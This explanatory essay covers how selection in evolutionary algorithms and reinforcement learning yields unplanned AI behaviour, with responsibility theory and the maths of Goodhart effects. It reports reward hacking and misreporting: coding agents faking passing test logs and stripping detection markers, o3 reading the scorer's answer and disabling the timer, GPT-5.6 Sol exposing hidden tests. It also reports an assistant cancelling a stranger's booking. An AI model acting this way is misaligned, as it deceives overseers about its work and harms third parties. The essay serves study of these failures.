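# The ethics of AI behaviour that is selected rather than specified: distinct problems, responsibility and constraint

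## What does it mean for an AI system's behaviour to be selected rather than designed?

Artificial intelligence systems get their behaviour in two broad ways. A programmer can write down what a system should do, such as the rule for each deduction in a tax calculator. Or a developer can build a process that generates many variants, scores each one, and makes the high scorers more common or more likely. This second process is selection, and it produces part of the behaviour of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. The score is the process's objective, called fitness in evolutionary algorithms and reward in reinforcement learning. Selected behaviour is whatever a system does because doing it scored well, whether or not anyone specified or foresaw it.

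This matters to ethics because people usually judge engineers by their decisions. When a bridge collapses, investigators can check the drawings and find out who signed them. When behaviour is selected, there may be no design for the behaviour itself, only for the process that led to it. It is hard to say whether that changes anything morally without some idea of how selection works.

### One cycle of an evolutionary algorithm

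Evolution in a computer needs the same ingredients as evolution in nature, which *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) lists as replication, variation and selection. A program can use them to evolve a walking robot without anyone specifying how it should walk. The program starts with a population of candidates, each a block of data, such as the numbers that set how the robot moves its legs. It changes some of those numbers at random. It then runs every candidate and scores it with a fitness function, which for a walking robot might be the distance covered before a fall. Finally, it copies the best scorers to make the next generation and repeats the process.

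Developers now often use a language model to supply the variation. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes the loop shared by systems that evolve computer programs this way. The language model proposes a specific edit to one stored program or combines ideas from several. An evaluation function runs and scores the new program, which then goes into the database with its score. The edits are no longer random, but scores still guide the search.

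### One cycle of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually trains a single policy, a rule that gives the probability of each next action in a given situation. For a language model, the policy is the model itself. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, divides the training of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) into three stages. First, the model attempts a task inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can read files and run commands. The training software then scores the attempt, for instance by counting how many tests the model's code passes. Finally, a learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the adjusted model makes the next round of attempts.

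The adjustment step is worth seeing in numbers. In one common method, which Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, set out, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the software compares them with each other. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, each attempt gets an "advantage":

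A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the attempt's reward, μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. If the model makes four attempts, and one passes (reward 1) while three fail (reward 0), the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. The formula contains no term for how an attempt earned its reward, so the update reinforces correct code and code that passes because of a flaw in the tests equally.

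An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of separate candidates and discards those that score poorly, while reinforcement learning keeps one policy and shifts its probabilities. The distinction can blur, as it does in the method used in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025), which creates slightly altered copies of a model, scores them all, and averages the alterations, weighted by score, into a single updated model. The paper's largest population exceeds a million copies per update, compared with a maximum of 1,440 in a 2017 experiment it cites. For the moral questions, the difference between evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning probably matters less than the fact that the score determines which behaviour persists in both.

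### Why the objective is nearly always a proxy

A computer can sometimes score exactly what the designer wants. If a program searches for the factors of a large number, for example, multiplication checks the answer. Most aims can't be scored so exactly. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, discusses a robot that cleans an office. An accurate score might require somebody to test the carpet by hand before and after every run, which is impractical for a process that needs a great many runs. It is easier to glance around the room, or to use the robot's own reading of how much dirt it has picked up. Such measures are proxies, which stand in for an aim that nobody can score directly.

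Developers of language models have the same problem. They want answers that are truthful, helpful and safe, but these properties are hard to define with a simple algorithm, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Developers therefore train a second model to predict which answers human raters prefer, have an AI model judge the answers, or use an automatic checker such as a set of software tests. Even the automatic checker, which seems the safest of these, typically examines only the final result, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning can earn the same score as a sound derivation.

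Wang and colleagues write the designer's true objective as r\*(x, y), where x is the situation and y is the system's output, and the proxy as r̃(x, y). The proxy gap is r\* − r̃. This gap may do little damage while high scores and good results go together, as they typically do early in training. It becomes dangerous as optimisation pressure increases, that is, as the process searches harder and more widely for a higher score. Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

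### How an unspecified strategy wins

In an invented example of selection, a company wants a robot that leaves an office clean. It mounts a camera on the ceiling and scores each run by the share of visible dirt that disappears within ten minutes. It starts with 100 slightly different controllers, the programs that steer the robot. The better ones pick up crumbs and clear about 70% of the dirt. A random change in how one controller turns makes it push crumbs ahead of the brush and leave them under the edge of a rug, out of the camera's view. It picks up 20% of the dirt and hides another 70%, so it scores 90%.

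After each round, the company's software keeps the top 20 controllers and makes five copies of each. One dirt-hiding controller becomes five, and all five reach the next top 20 and become 25. Those 25 then fill every place in the top 20, so after three rounds all 100 controllers hide dirt. (This ignores new random changes, which would slow the spread a little.) The best score has risen from 70 to 90, and the share of dirt that actually leaves the room has fallen from 70% to 20%.

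It is hard to say when anybody chose this behaviour. No engineer wrote a rule about rugs, and the whole strategy came from a random change to the controller's turning, not from a plan. The closest anyone came to choosing it was deciding to score what a camera could see, which would look sensible to anyone picturing a robot that picks things up. Reinforcement learning could produce the same behaviour with a single policy. If one attempt in eight happens to push crumbs under the rug, that attempt earns an above-average reward, and the update makes the behaviour more likely. Lehman describes similar robots, including one that earns points for each mess it cleans and so scores best by making new messes.

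### Three outcomes that people run together

"The system did something nobody asked for" can describe quite different events, and the differences matter when people start to assign blame.

Suppose the search had instead favoured a controller that follows the skirting boards first because dust gathers there, which no engineer had noticed. That strategy is as unplanned as the rug trick, but the company would be delighted with it. Lehman and colleagues, who collected anecdotes from researchers in digital evolution, likewise distinguish solutions that exceeded the experimenters' expectations from results that exposed a badly specified fitness function.

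The rug trick is reward hacking, also called specification gaming, which means scoring well on an objective while defeating its purpose. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines it as improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome, and adds that one can explain the neglect of unmeasured qualities without assuming a malicious agent. Some researchers use a stricter definition, under which the true objective has to get worse as the proxy improves. The invented robot's behaviour meets that definition too. Lehman distinguishes reward hacking from negative side effects, where the system achieves its goal but causes a harm that the objective left out, as when a robot reaches its destination but breaks a vase on the way.

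A third possibility is that a trait earns no reward itself but is inherited along with one that does. Suppose the random change in the robot's turning also makes it slower to stop when something moves in front of it. The test room contained no people, so this never affected a score, and all 100 copies inherit it. An engineer who searched the objective for loopholes might find the rug problem but would miss this one, because it exploits no loophole. Something similar may happen in language models. Wang and colleagues cite recent evidence that training on seemingly harmless shortcuts can lead to wider misbehaviour, including deception, that nobody directly rewarded.

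Whether a solution is clever or a reward hack depends on what the designer wanted, so nobody can tell which it is by examining the robot alone. If the company only needed the office to look tidy for an hour, using the rug is an easy and good solution. Designers are often unsure what they wanted until they see a result they dislike. Researchers in digital evolution regularly learn from their experiments that they had asked for something other than what they thought.

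### Second-order engineering and speed

The term "second-order engineering" comes from *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021). It means building an evolutionary system that then builds the robot, whereas in first-order engineering people build the robot directly. The paper is about physical robots that reproduce, with 3D printers and assembly machines making the offspring from a digital specification. Its main concern is that chance and complexity weaken people's influence over the end product. The paper also calls selection "blind" because the most effective solution to the task prevails, whatever its other consequences.

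The idea extends fairly easily to reinforcement learning, where engineers write the tasks, the reward and the learning rule, and training produces the behaviour. When language models are used to evolve programs, engineers are one step further from the product, because a model that was itself trained writes the variants. People have less influence over the result, but they still choose the starting material, the test environment and the objective, and decide how long to search and what to release. Eiben and colleagues also observe that people could, in principle, examine each new specification before a robot is built and destroy the ones that fail a safety test.

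Speed makes that last safeguard difficult. Selection is "accelerated" when the search tries and keeps candidates faster than people can inspect them. Huang and colleagues report that one unit of DeepSeek's infrastructure, with around 160 machines, runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, and more than 380,000 at once. Some of these sandboxes are used to test models rather than train them, so the count somewhat overstates the amount of selection. Still, at one minute per sandbox, a person would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years, to inspect one day's output. People can therefore inspect only samples or leave the inspection to other software.

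Some searches produce few enough candidates for people to inspect. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) analysed 121 runs of program evolution and found that a typical run of 100 iterations produces about 100 programs. An engineer could read all of them. Whether people can keep up depends on the search, so anyone who claims that inspection was impossible should have to support the claim with numbers.

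### The control and knowledge conditions

Philosophers usually name two conditions for blame to be appropriate. The control condition requires that the person had enough control over the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry gives one standard reading of this, which is that the person could have done otherwise. The knowledge condition requires that the person foresaw the outcome or should have.

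The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the second condition with an example. John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, his ignorance seems to excuse him. Most philosophers think it excuses him much less if the ignorance was his own fault, for example because he never read the warning sign above the button. They disagree about how much he had to foresee. Some require him to have believed that this exact kind of harm, such as a broken arm, might follow. Others require only that he believed somebody might get hurt.

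That disagreement applies directly to selected behaviour. The company with the cleaning robot could have changed the objective, but it had little control over which strategy the search would find. Its engineers never thought of the rug, though they may well have known that such searches tend to exploit whatever a score leaves out. If blame requires foresight of the specific strategy, they have an excuse, and there may be a responsibility gap, meaning a harm that someone should answer for although nobody meets the conditions for blame. If foresight of the general kind of failure is enough, the excuse is much weaker, and it weakens further as such failures become better known.

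## What have such systems done that nobody asked for?

Researchers have encountered unplanned strategies since at least the 1990s. The early cases are still worth knowing because the systems, tiny by today's standards, were simple enough for someone to work out exactly what had happened.

### Early cases from digital evolution

Many of the best-documented early cases come from the anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues published in 2018. In one, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. He hoped they would develop clever limbs or snake-like motions to travel over simulated ground, and he scored each one by its average speed over a life of ten simulated seconds. The creatures that scored best were tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some of them somersaulted to get a little farther. A tall object gains speed as it falls, and falling takes no coordination. To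 prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before the scoring began.

GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scores each candidate by how many tests it passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which the researchers kept in text files. One candidate deleted the files. The test code then gave it and all the other candidates perfect scores, though the programs were still broken.

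The empty list passed because of a gap in the tests, and a better test would have caught it. Deleting the files was worse because it damaged the scoring itself, so the score no longer carried any information about any candidate. Both kinds of failure also occur in newer systems.

At least one of these early solutions would probably have killed somebody if used outside a simulation. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. He wanted a quick but gentle stop, so the score rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft and the pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious. These solutions created a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress.

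Charles Ofria's experiment probably has the most bearing on later worries about AI. It used digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computer time. Organisms that copied themselves faster became more common, although nobody had written a fitness function. Ofria wanted to study how they coped with harmful mutations, so he needed to stop them from getting faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

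Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. Ofria realised that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some mutants stopped copying themselves on those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly once they were back in the population. He changed the test to give organisms the same random mix of inputs they normally received. This helped, but some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still outpace its ancestors afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

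The organisms needed no idea of a test or a purpose to behave as if they were hiding. Ofria's filter deleted the fast mutants that looked fast in the test, so the fast mutants left to multiply were the ones that looked slow there. In effect, the filter made looking slow in the test part of the objective.

Stories like these show that such strategies are possible, but nobody can calculate a rate from them. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and picked 32 of the 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the uneventful runs. The opposite bias also exists, because researchers often fix the bug and never publish the surprise. Lehman and colleagues also warn that loopholes look obvious in hindsight, which matters when judging what an engineer should have foreseen.

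In the best-known early example from reinforcement learning, OpenAI trained an agent in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The company wanted the agent to win races but rewarded it for the game's score, which rises when the boat collects items along the track. The agent learned to drive in circles through the same three items, catching fire as it went, instead of finishing the race.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, points out that the agent steering the boat had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played. It therefore could not tell that its designers would reject what it was doing. That explanation is much less convincing for systems built on language models, which can often describe what their designers wanted.

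### A coding agent that rewrites its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents. It starts with one agent, made up of a language model and code that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems and archives it if it can still edit code. The language model never changes. Each experiment ran for 80 rounds and produced one new agent per round.

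Much of what this search found was welcome. The share of problems that the best agent solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Nobody specified the changes behind these gains. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which developed the system with a laboratory at the University of British Columbia, mentions a step that checks each repair, a history of failed attempts, and a routine that generates several solutions and ranks them.

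These benchmark scores are also proxies, but the evidence suggests that the gains mostly didn't come from tricks. The improvements still helped when the researchers swapped in a different language model, and a version that evolved only on Python problems also got better at Rust, C++ and Go. A trick that exploits one set of tests wouldn't usually transfer to other models and programming languages.

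The same search also produced reward hacking. Instead of running the tests on their code, some agents wrote a fake log in which the tests had passed. The log became part of the text the agent read later, so the agent went on as if its code had passed. The researchers then wrote a new scoring function for this problem and set the system to improve its score. The function detected faked tool use through special markers that the researchers had added. In many cases the system found real remedies, but in others it removed the markers despite an explicit instruction not to, and one agent that did so got a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues found that the system gamed its score more often when it could see the scoring functions.

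This resembles GenProg's deleted files, except that here the researchers had thought of the problem and forbidden it in writing. The instruction didn't help much because an agent lost no points under the objective for ignoring it, so selection did nothing to enforce it. The researchers caught the behaviour because the archive keeps a history of every change. To their credit, they published it themselves, though Sakana AI reports only that it happened in "some cases" and doesn't give a frequency.

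Google now offers customers a system of the same general kind, AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to evolve programs. Its user guide treats reward hacking as a normal hazard. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that AlphaEvolve may find inputs that make the evaluator return artificially high scores, for example by exploiting the way computers store numbers, as Feldt's braking software did in 1997. It also warns about users who write their constraints as penalties:

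Objective = Score − w × Penalty

Here w sets how heavily a violation counts. Suppose that breaking a constraint adds 10 to the score and incurs a penalty of 6. Selection then favours the candidate that breaks it, by 4 points. The formula penalises violations but does not rule them out, though the designer may have meant the constraint as a prohibition. The guide describes risks rather than incidents, so it is evidence that Google expects such behaviour, but not of how often users encounter it.

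### An assistant that cancelled a stranger's booking

In all of these cases, the people who ran the search bore the consequences of the unexpected behaviour. In April 2026, an AI assistant in Australia harmed a stranger in a way nobody had planned. The harm was trivial compared with the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face that July, but the case shows how the problem might look in ordinary life.

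SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a repost of a BBC report, describes a case that ABC News in Australia reported in August. A Melbourne man who runs an AI company asked his assistant to book pilates classes. He was using OpenClaw, a tool that lets people give tasks to an AI model over WhatsApp, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The assistant got around the gym's rules and booked him into classes months in advance. He then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for a class. The assistant found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so it cancelled the reservation of the person at the top of the list, which moved the man from fourth place to third. He asked the assistant to reverse the cancellation, but it couldn't.

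Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls this incident Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), a government agency that advises the public on cyber security, discusses it as an example of specification gaming. It says the assistant did what the user had asked, but in a way he hadn't explicitly approved.

The request was partly to blame. A person on a waiting list can normally move up only if somebody ahead drops out, so the assistant had hardly any legitimate way to succeed. The man says he had no intention of cancelling anyone's place, and there's no particular reason to doubt him. But the story rests on his own account, and he has since deleted the blog post where he gave it and declined a BBC interview.

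It's also unclear whether this behaviour was selected at all. Nobody was scoring the assistant when it cancelled the booking, so any selection must have happened during training, which may have rewarded the model for getting past obstacles in other tasks. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it for this case. The assistant may have taken a badly worded request literally.

### How often models cheat on tests

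Estimating how often a model does something nobody asked for requires running it many times and checking what it did. METR did this in 2025, mostly with OpenAI's o3. METR's tests don't train the model, so o3 received no reward for a high score. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat in training, where cheating did earn reward, and carried the behaviour over to tests that look similar.

In one task, o3 had to write fast code for a graphics chip, and a scoring program compared the code's result with a correct answer. o3's code searched the running program for the answer that the scorer had already calculated, and returned that. It also disabled a function that the timer relied on, so the code seemed to run almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably answered that its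 hacks were what the user wanted.

Rates of reward hacking varied widely between tasks. On HCAST, a broad set of tasks, an early version of o3 hacked its reward in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it did so more than 43 times as often, or in roughly 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests that the difference may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which fits what Zhang and colleagues found. But the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR used different software to run the model on them, so the cause isn't certain.

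METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat, which made almost no difference. In another version of the prompt, METR asked o3 to help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, and o3 still hacked its reward in 14 of 20 attempts. This small sample is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%. METR concedes that the scenario was contrived and that o3 might act differently if it believed the stakes were real.

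People who took the same tests cheated far less. They earned more for higher scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. The comparison isn't perfect, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

All these numbers depend on someone deciding what counts as cheating. For RE-Bench, METR's staff looked at suspiciously high scores and then read every run of the tasks where they had found a hack. For HCAST, a second AI model flagged suspicious runs and people reviewed them. When METR tried both methods on an older model's runs, the methods found five cases in total, but only two of the five were found by both. METR therefore thinks its totals may be significant underestimates.

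Some runs were hard to classify even after careful reading. On one task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers from a file, although no such answers existed. METR counted this as reward hacking because it seemed to be something the model had learned in training, but another evaluator could reasonably have called it a mistake.

Later work has tried to measure the effect of reinforcement learning more directly. Paper Notes' *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a summary of a 2026 conference paper, describes tests of 13 models on tasks such as processing data and analysing logs. DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model whose later training relied on reinforcement learning. Because both models faced identical tasks, this is some of the better evidence that selection produces the behaviour, but it covers only one pair of models, and they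 may differ in other ways. Some models with rates near zero also exploited flaws once the tasks got harder.

### When cheating makes the measurement unusable

In June 2026, disagreement over how to treat cheating made one of METR's main measurements almost meaningless. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model can complete in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the estimate comes from more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

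METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task the model's intermediate submissions contained code to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. It then calculated the time horizon in three ways:

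| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same runs of the same model. METR doesn't consider any of them robust, and it's hard to see how it could have picked one, because stealing the answer doesn't show whether a model can do the task. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can change how often a model cheats, so the detected rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

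The evaluation wasn't fully independent. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

METR took some comfort from how blatant the behaviour was, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This can happen without any intention to deceive, as it did with Ofria's organisms when his test removed the fast copiers it could recognise and left the ones it couldn't. If developers train models against the cheating they detect, a lower rate of detected cheating could mean that the models cheat less or that they cheat in ways the tests miss.

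## Does a wider search make an unethical strategy more likely?

The cases so far show that a search can arrive at strategies nobody wanted, but not whether a wider search is more likely to. Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020) argue in *An unethical optimization principle* that it usually is. They consider commercial AI, such as a system that searches a vast number of pricing rules for the one that earns an insurer the most. They claim that such a system will choose an unethical strategy disproportionately often unless its objective adequately accounts for possible penalties.

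### What the principle assumes

Beale and colleagues call a strategy unethical if stakeholders might later punish the company for it, whether through fines, compensation or boycotts. One of their examples is a 2018 British newspaper report that several motor insurers quoted noticeably higher prices to "Mohammed Smith" than to "John Smith" when every other detail matched. The search's estimate of profit would include the extra premiums from such a rule but not the cost of a lawsuit. Their definition of "unethical" is narrower than the ordinary one because it leaves out wrongs that nobody would punish.

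In symbols, the model is:

A = T + C − Q

A is the return that the search estimates, T is the return the company ends up with, C is the cost of any later penalty, and Q covers other errors in the forecast. C is zero for an ethical strategy. If ethical and unethical strategies do equally well after any penalties, the unethical ones must look better during the search, because the estimate leaves their penalties out. Penalties also differ between strategies, which will usually make the estimated returns of unethical strategies vary more.

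The model needs three numbers. The share of available strategies that are unethical is η (eta). The amount by which their average estimated return is higher is Δ (delta). The extra spread in their returns is γ (gamma), so γ = 0.2 means that their standard deviation is 20% larger. The search draws strategies at random, independently of each other, and keeps the one with the highest estimated return. If p is the chance that this winner is unethical, the "unethical odds ratio", written Υ (upsilon), is:

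Υ = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)]

The odds ratio compares the odds that the search selects an unethical strategy with the odds that a random pick does. A ratio of 1 means that searching makes no difference. If the ratio is 10 and 5% of strategies are unethical, the search selects an unethical one about 35% of the time.

### One hundred strategies against a million

Suppose that one strategy in a hundred is unethical and that returns follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The unethical strategies average half a standard deviation more than the others but vary no more (η = 0.01, Δ = 0.5, γ = 0). Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019), in *An Unethical Optimization Principle*, the preprint of the same paper, give the exact chance that the winner is unethical when the search tries m unethical strategies and n ethical ones:

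p = m ∫ F(Δ + (1 + γ)x)^n · f(x) · F(x)^(m−1) dx

Here F(x) is the chance that an ethical strategy returns less than x, and f(x) is the corresponding density. The integral runs over every return x that the best unethical strategy might have before its advantage is added, and F(Δ + (1 + γ)x)^n is the chance that all n ethical strategies return less than it does with the advantage.

A search of 100 strategies contains one unethical strategy and 99 ethical ones, so the formula reduces to the average of F(0.5 + x)^99 over a normal distribution. If the unethical strategy is typical of its kind (x = 0), it beats any single rival 69% of the time but practically never beats all 99. If it is two standard deviations better than typical (x = 2), it scores 2.5 and beats any single rival 99.4% of the time and all 99 about 54% of the time. Averaging over every value of x gives the unethical strategy about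 a 3.2% chance of beating all 99.

A shortcut shows why the chance grows with the size of the search. For any score y, divide the height of the unethical strategies' bell curve by the height of the ethical strategies' curve:

φ(y − 0.5) / φ(y) = e^(0.5y − 0.125)

This ratio rises with y, so unethical strategies are more over-represented at higher scores. The best of 100 strategies typically scores about 2.5, where the ratio is 3.1. The best of a million typically scores about 4.9, where the ratio is 10.2. Multiplying 10.2 by the starting odds of 1 to 99 gives odds of about 0.103, or a 9.3% chance that the strategy is unethical.

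| Strategies tried | Typical best score | Over-representation at that score | Chance the winner is unethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.1 times | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 6.2 times | 5.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 10.2 times | 9.3% |

Making the search 10,000 times as wide makes an unethical winner about three times as likely. Beale and colleagues prove that with normal returns the chance approaches certainty as the search grows. That holds with these numbers, but the chance rises so slowly that the search would have to try something like 10²⁰ independent strategies before the winner was more likely than not to be unethical.

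### Why fat tails stop the growth

The result depends heavily on how common extreme returns are. Under a normal distribution, they are very rare and become much rarer as they get larger. Under a fat-tailed distribution, they occur far more often, as they do in the stock market. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, where the chance of a return above x is x^(−ν), and a smaller ν (nu) means a fatter tail.

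Suppose returns are Pareto and unethical ones vary more by a factor of 1 + γ. An unethical strategy then returns more than x whenever its underlying draw exceeds x / (1 + γ), and the chance of this is:

(x / (1 + γ))^(−ν) = (1 + γ)^ν · x^(−ν)

That is the ethical strategies' chance multiplied by (1 + γ)^ν. The multiplier doesn't contain x, so going further up the scale no longer increases the unethical strategies' relative advantage, and Υ settles at (1 + γ)^ν however wide the search becomes. With ν = 7, the limit is about 1.4 if γ is 0.05 and about 17 if γ is 0.5. If one strategy in a hundred is unethical, the winner is unethical about 1.4% or 15% of the time, respectively.

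When returns have fat tails, a higher average alone gives unethical strategies no lasting advantage. With ν = 3 and Δ = 0.5, an unethical strategy is 37% more likely than an ethical one to return more than 5, but only 3% more likely to return more than 50. As the search widens and the winning return grows, the extra 0.5 hardly matters, so the chance of an unethical winner falls back towards 1%.

The preprint simulates searches of 10,000 strategies each, one in ten of them unethical. The fat-tailed returns followed Student's t distribution with 12 degrees of freedom, whose tails are only slightly fatter than those of a normal distribution.

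| Advantage of unethical strategies | Normal: share of top 200 | Normal: chance of winning | Fat-tailed: share of top 200 | Fat-tailed: chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 10.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| Average higher by 0.5 | 25.7% | 41.4% | 21.3% | 20.4% |
| Returns vary 20% more | 20.0% | 54.0% | 18.3% | 33.7% |
| Both | 38.6% | 86.8% | 32.1% | 50.1% |

With normally distributed returns, the single best strategy is clearly more likely to be unethical than one picked at random from the top 200. With a fatter tail, if unethical strategies differ only in having a higher average return, the single best is about as likely to be unethical as a random pick from the top 200. In both cases, extra variation in the returns of unethical strategies affects the single best strategy more than a higher average does, although it matters less for the top 200. A company might therefore look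 at a broad sample of good strategies, see only a modest ethical problem, and still end up with an unethical strategy.

### Selecting for error

The missing penalty in Beale and colleagues' objective is one example of a more general problem. Any proxy score equals the true value plus some error, so selecting the highest score also selects for error. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that selecting the highest score can break the connection between a score and its purpose.

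Regressional Goodhart is the unavoidable one. If errors are random, a very high scorer has probably been both good and lucky. When true value and error are independent and normal, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show how much of a high score to believe:

expected true value above average = score above average × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

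If value and error vary equally, a candidate that scores 4 points above average is probably only 2 points better than average. This is disappointing but not dangerous, because a higher score still means a better candidate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of the problem to beat, because anyone who knows about the error can discount the score.

Extremal Goodhart is more serious. A proxy may track its purpose well within the range where people tested it but fail outside that range, which is where a hard search goes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that under-reports wind above the speed its makers designed it for. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) puts many coding-agent failures in this category, including 2,243 attempts whose hollow implementations satisfied the automatic checker.

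Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a score without improving what it measures, such as a teacher who simply raises pupils' marks. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant give the possibly untrue example of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. The categories can overlap. The GenProg candidate that deleted the answer files looks like a causal failure because it changed the score directly, but one could also call it extremal because nobody had checked whether the scoring worked without those files.

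### Fat tails in the error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a search that accepts only scores above a rising threshold. It assumes that the true value and the error in the score are independent. If the error has a light tail and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps rising without limit. If the error has a sufficiently fatter tail than the value, the expected true value eventually returns to what it would be without any search.

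An invented example shows why. A candidate's score is its true value plus an error. True value is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. Error alone pushes a score past 10 about once in a thousand draws, while true value alone would do so less than once in 10²³, so practically every score above 10 is due to error. Selecting candidates that score above 4 raises the average true value from 0 to about 1.1, but the average falls to 0.3 with a threshold of 10 and to 0.03 with a threshold of 100.

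In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) give a rough rule for when stricter selection on a measure can become counterproductive if its errors have fat tails. Even when the measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal, keeping less than the top 14% can be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.9, the figure is 49%.

Fat tails ease the problem of unethical strategies but worsen the problem of error because the two models put the fat tail in different places. Beale and colleagues give ethical and unethical strategies the same kind of tail, so an enormous return can come from either group, but is more likely to come from the ethical one because it is much larger. Kwa and colleagues give only the error a fat tail, so an enormous score nearly always comes from error. A search with fat-tailed returns may therefore be less likely to pick an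 unethical strategy than one with normal returns, but the strategy it picks may still be much worse than it looks.

The reassurance about ethics no longer holds if only the unethical strategies have the fatter tail, because the preprint shows that the winner of a wide enough search is then almost certain to be unethical. This condition seems plausible for reward hacking. Honest code can run only as fast as the graphics chip allows, but o3 made its code seem almost infinitely fast by tampering with the timer. I expect many other cheats that interfere with scoring to have a fatter tail too.

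### Where the argument is weak

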